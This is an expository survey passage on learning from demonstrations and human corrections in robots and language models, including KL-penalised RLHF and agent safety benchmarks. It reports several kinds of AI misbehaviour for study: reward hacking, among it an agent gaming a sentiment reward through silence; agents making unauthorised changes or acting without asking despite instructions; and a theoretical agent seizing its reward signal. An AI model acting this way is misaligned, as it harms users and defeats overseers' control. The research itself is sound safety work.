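*RLIF* also notes that imitation from recordings needs no practice on the real machine, an advantage this kind of training partly gives up. Practice under an expert's supervision might still be safer than unsupervised practice. The paper leaves the safety of such exploration to future work, so its learning results are not evidence that the method prevents damage.

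### Large robot models that learn from their own attempts

HIL-SERL trains a small network from scratch for each task. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a single large model that could already perform many tasks. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms. It had first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The researchers then used a method they call RECAP to improve its performance at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

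1. The model learns the chosen task from demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
3. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the robot will need. Failed attempts get a large additional penalty.
4. RECAP uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad. It labels every human correction as good automatically.
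5. The model trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works afterwards, the input always asks for a good action.

The label depends on the advantage, the same quantity that COACH estimates from a teacher's feedback. Suppose the robot is expected to need 300 more steps. If it is expected to need 230 after taking 50 steps, it has saved 20 steps and the advantage is +20. If it is expected to need 290, it has lost 40 steps and the advantage is −40. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data counted as good.

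Compared with a version of the model that had learned the task only from demonstrations, practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90 per cent in every task except varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The espresso improvement came from 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections made the robot about 50 per cent more productive.

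Amin and colleagues explain that corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot what to try, but less useful for refining details such as speed. Taking over disrupts the task, and even expert operators can't do it with consistent quality. The robot does little deliberate exploration and mostly tries what already looks best, with some randomness. The researchers consider this reasonable because the demonstrations have taught it sensible behaviour. Abbeel and Ng made much the same argument for their helicopter 20 years earlier.

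The failure rate does not measure damage. In the espresso task, an attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee, dropped the metal holder for the grounds, or took longer than 200 seconds. Most failures in box assembly came from running out of time, which is harmless. A robot could also bump into something, recover and still succeed, and the reward would then include the lost time but not the bump. Amin and colleagues report no separate count of collisions or damage and describe no force limits, though the arms stood in a fixed position, which limited what they could reach.

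One experiment comes closer to a safety problem. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier model to get it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text, this needed no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected episodes for the same experiment, so the teacher's role is unclear. A designer might use this procedure to remove a dangerous habit, but the robot would first have to show the habit repeatedly, which is acceptable when the result is a badly folded shirt but not when it is a fall.

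### A comparison from 2026

Researchers have continued to develop HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026) changes how the agent estimates values around people's actions, to help it learn more from each correction. An industrial arm learned five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, starting from 20 successful demonstrations of each. A person corrected it during practice with the same kind of hand-held controller. The paper compares ReF-HIL with methods including HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and the recent SiLRI.

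The experiments measured success without help, the amount of human intervention and efficiency. These measures show whether the robot makes good use of its teacher, but none of them counts unsafe contacts. *ReF-HIL* tests final policies separately, without human intervention, which can reveal when an agent relies on people to rescue it.

### What a falling intervention rate shows

In HIL-SERL, the intervention rate is the share of steps in an episode during which the person controls the robot, averaged over 20 episodes. It started high and fell to zero, while the rate for HG-DAgger did not fall consistently. This decline, together with the 100 unassisted successes on each task, is strong evidence that the robots became competent but weaker evidence that they became safe, because a person may step in less often for several reasons.

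Suppose a robot makes 100 dangerous moves an hour and its supervisor stops 90 of them. A week later, the supervisor stops only 9 an hour. The robot may have improved so that it now makes only 10 dangerous moves an hour, of which the supervisor misses 1. Or the robot may still make 100, and the supervisor may have grown tired and now miss 91 of them. The supervisor intervenes equally often in both cases, but 91 times as many dangerous moves get through in the second.

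There are other reasons to be cautious about using the intervention rate to measure safety. Luo and colleagues intervened both to prevent bad outcomes and to help a stuck robot, so their rate reflects slow progress as well as danger. They also deliberately intervened less as the robot improved. In the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues used no corrections, partly because a robot working nearly as fast as a skilled operator is hard to correct. A fast robot may therefore receive less help when its mistakes are hardest to stop. *RLIF* trains the agent to avoid interventions, so a falling rate shows that training worked but is not an independent check on safety.

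Zero interventions is weak evidence of reliability when a robot has attempted only a few episodes. After 20 episodes without an intervention, the robot could still need help in up to 14 per cent of episodes, at 95 per cent confidence.

Success without help is better evidence of safety when any serious accident would also make the task fail. A robot cannot insert a memory card that it has snapped, so 100 successful insertions show that none of those 100 cards snapped. The robot could still have used excessive force on the slot or hit a nearby hand.

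Researchers could separate the teacher's contribution to safety from the engineers' by training the same robot with and without corrections, under the same force limits, and counting hard contacts. Luo and colleagues ran most of this experiment when they removed the corrections, but they compared only success. Their controller checked a thousand times a second whether the target was too far from the arm. By logging how often it limited the force, they could have measured how often the agent tried to push too hard and whether the corrections reduced this.

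## Language models trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement

Developers commonly train language models in the order Smart and Kaelbling used for their robot, with demonstrations first and practice afterwards. A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens*, so its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. In the first stage, it learns by behaviour cloning to predict written examples of good answers. In the second, it writes its own answers and receives a score for each.

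A language model's bad answer during training usually does no damage, and the next attempt starts from a fresh prompt. Safety during learning therefore matters less than it does for a robot that could fall down a staircase, and most research concerns the behaviour of the finished model. Demonstrations still influence that behaviour, because many developers penalise the model during reinforcement learning for moving away from what it learned by imitation.

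### What the penalty allows

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made this recipe well known. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how contractors wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate and then ranked its answers. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the rankings, and the language model practised against its scores. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model that pursues these scores too hard begins to exploit the reward model's errors. The language model maximises the average of

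r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy after imitation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved from π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

summed over all possible answers. Its unit is the *nat*. A model that always does something the imitating model did once in a thousand times has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

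The best policy under this objective multiplies each π₀(y) by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a mail assistant is tidying an inbox. After imitation it deletes everything with probability 0.001, and a faulty reward model scores deletion at 1 and everything else at 0. The trained assistant then deletes everything 0.27 per cent of the time with β = 1, 13 per cent with β = 0.2, and 96 per cent with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, always deleting would incur a penalty of only 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69 and gain a reward of 1.

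An action with probability zero after imitation would stay at zero whatever the value of β, but neural networks rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the policy that scores best on the penalised objective therefore still produces bad outputs with some probability, and that any policy less likely to produce them must score worse.

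### Close to the copy, far from the person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem with the penalty, which is that it keeps the agent close to a model's predictions of a trusted person, while the designer wants the agent to stay close to what that person would actually do.

Suppose the person would never delete the whole inbox, but the imitating model does so with probability 0.001. The imitator is still an excellent copy, since the divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes deletes the inbox and the person never would.

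The gap is widest in unfamiliar situations. Behaviour cloning is unreliable there because its errors compound, but Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator causes problems. Their imitator is Bayesian and considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each additional bit in a hypothesis's description halves its initial weight.

One hypothesis is that the person behaves as usual until some event first happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. It makes the same predictions as the ordinary hypothesis until the event, so no amount of data from before then counts against it. If its description is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then act as this hypothesis predicts, for a total penalty of at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats. A real description of reward-seeking behaviour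 would need more than 20 bits, but the agent incurs the penalty only once, however long it continues.

Their main theorem generalizes this by showing that, after any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed divergence of the imitator. The limit on divergence depends mainly on the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the reward and the event, and it doesn't depend on how safely the person being imitated acted.

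More demonstrations help very little. They make some new events familiar, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem implies harm only if getting nearly maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward signal. The agent must also be capable enough to find a policy that gets this much reward. No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model.

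### The silent teacher

The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, another program rated how positive the reply sounded, and this rating, from 0 to 1, was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the imitating model that the agent had to stay close to. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty for diverging from this model, so they capped the agent's total divergence over the conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

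An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. The first few silences used much of the allowance. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and hence more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it learned only part of this behavior.

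GPT-3.5 compared the teachers' behaviour and chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

If an agent can always stay silent within a 10-nat limit on its divergence from Mixtral, then Mixtral itself must stay silent in at least one in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers in the training data answered remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. The limit therefore kept the agent close to Mixtral, but probably not to the people Mixtral imitates.

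The experiment also shows why a per-token average can mislead. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 per token, which looks tiny. But when the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the total, the 20-nat agent sent empty messages more often, while the 10-nat agent sent them about as often as before.

This result supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, for only a small penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. That behaviour was silence, which is rude but not catastrophic, and the agent didn't find it by waiting for an unprecedented event. The evidence also comes from one model, one task and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

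### An imitator that leaves room for a question

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models of the person are equally plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average (ordinary imitator) | Minimum (pessimistic imitator) |
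|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old mail | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Reply | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Delete everything | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that always deletes everything has a divergence of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the ordinary imitator, but any chance of deletion makes the divergence from the pessimistic imitator infinite. The pessimistic imitator's minimum probabilities add up to only 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person for help. If the true model of the person is always among the plausible ones, an agent is guaranteed to be at least as close to the person as it is to this imitator.

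The probability of asking falls over time, since the sum of its cubes is finite, but it may fall only slightly faster than the inverse cube root of the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 1 per cent after a million steps. A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) has since introduced a simpler, though still theoretical, agent that hands control to a mentor when its own forecast falls too low.

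Some readers doubt that imitation is the weak point. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that an agent able to predict reward in a new situation can probably also predict normal behaviour there. Another replied that reward generalises further, since people can recognise a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are unlike anything they would do. If so, a limit based on normal behaviour would also block useful discoveries. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and aim for decent performance without catastrophe.

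Later tests of the ordinary penalty gave mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that the model exploited its judge's errors about as much at each value as with no penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model. But with a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the agent did better without the penalty, and good policies could be far from the imitator. A pessimistic reward model may therefore be a practical substitute for pessimism about the person.

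Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used this penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers now sometimes omit it, citing GLM-4.5 and Olmo. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, using data from a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it while keeping expected harm below a level the user chooses.

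### Adding expert solutions to practice

Models that learn to solve mathematics problems are often trained without a reward model, because a program can check the final answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is judged against the group's average score. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them, like an agent trying to solve the combination lock without help.

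*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that groups seven of the model's own attempts with one correct solution by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and compares each solution's reward with the group average. If all seven attempts fail, the average is 1/8, so the expert solution scores 0.875 above it and each failure 0.125 below. If six of the seven succeed, the expert solution is only 0.125 above average, the same as each success. The model therefore imitates the expert most when its own attempts fail most often. LUFFY also gives extra weight to expert steps that the model was unlikely to produce, because otherwise the model tends to learn only the steps it was already close to producing.

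Yan and colleagues reported an average of 50.1 per cent on six mathematics tests, against 45.5 for practice alone and 48.2 for imitation followed by practice. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, discovered that a software bug had weakened the comparison. During imitation, the program was discarding most of each batch of examples. They corrected this and a smaller error, and compared the ordinary sequence with LUFFY and similar methods:

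| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Imitation, then practice | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY, run again | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| HPT, as published | 52.7% | 21.5% |

After imitation and only 50 rounds of practice, the first model scored 55.6 per cent. This training used about half as much computation as LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT did better than the ordinary sequence (62.5 per cent against 59.9). Limozin and colleagues did not test whether mixing in expert solutions would help a model that had first learned properly by imitation.

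Researchers are still developing such methods. *MOER* (2026) gives the model the opening of an expert solution to start from, and *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) gives it only a description of a strategy, which is closer to guidance than a demonstration. Yan and colleagues and Limozin and colleagues measured whether answers were correct and did not measure safety.

Their results support one part of the comparison with robots, that demonstrations narrow exploration. After imitation, the Llama model began its practice with a success rate of about 60 per cent, while LUFFY stayed below 30 per cent for all 500 rounds. A LUFFY run of that length includes about 448,000 of the model's own attempts, so more than 300,000 of them were wrong. That many failures would be ruinous for a robot, but here they used only computing time.

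### Asking before acting

The comparison with robots is closer again when a trained model can send e-mail, delete files or change a company's servers, because some of these actions are irreversible. Task-completion scores are then a poor measure of safety. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed about 95 per cent of a set of harmless requests, but only 37 per cent without causing unintended harm. The tasks were designed to expose this problem, so unintended harm is probably less common in ordinary work.

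*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. The models met the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made a change without permission in 15.2 per cent. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, such as one to forward a message when two fitted the description, the models acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, even though they had been instructed to ask. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and the study did not measure the damage that followed from unauthorised changes.

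Agents are also poor at choosing what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from 300 programming and database tasks or made them unclear, and let agents question a program standing in for a person. Four models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three tries when given all the details, but 5 to 39 per cent when they had to find the gaps and ask about them. Many failures came from confident wrong assumptions, which also cause the simulated agents that ask only when unsure to fail. Reinforcement learning improved a smaller model's questions and success rate, and training on either kind of task also helped with the other. The study did not measure harm, so it doesn't show that the model learned to ask before dangerous actions.

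An agent may also fail to act on a danger that it can recognise. *SEAM* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the user's request included an added sentence describing the hazard, harmful actions fell by 16 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model. However, writing such a sentence requires knowing about the hazard in advance.

An agent can also apply a user's permission too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who told an agent not to ask before deleting a minor file. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The study found that such notes also affect how agents handle riskier tasks. One such task was removing a step that protected a company's storage. Without the note, the same agent had acted unsafely in none of 10 runs of that task.

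The software around the agent can require approval regardless of what the agent has learned. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 16 agent development kits and found that 12 offered a way to require approval or check an action first, but all 16 left approval off by default. Some makers of the tools agents use expect the application to ask for approval, while the kits leave that decision to the application's developer. A destructive action can therefore go ahead without approval even though nobody decided that it should.
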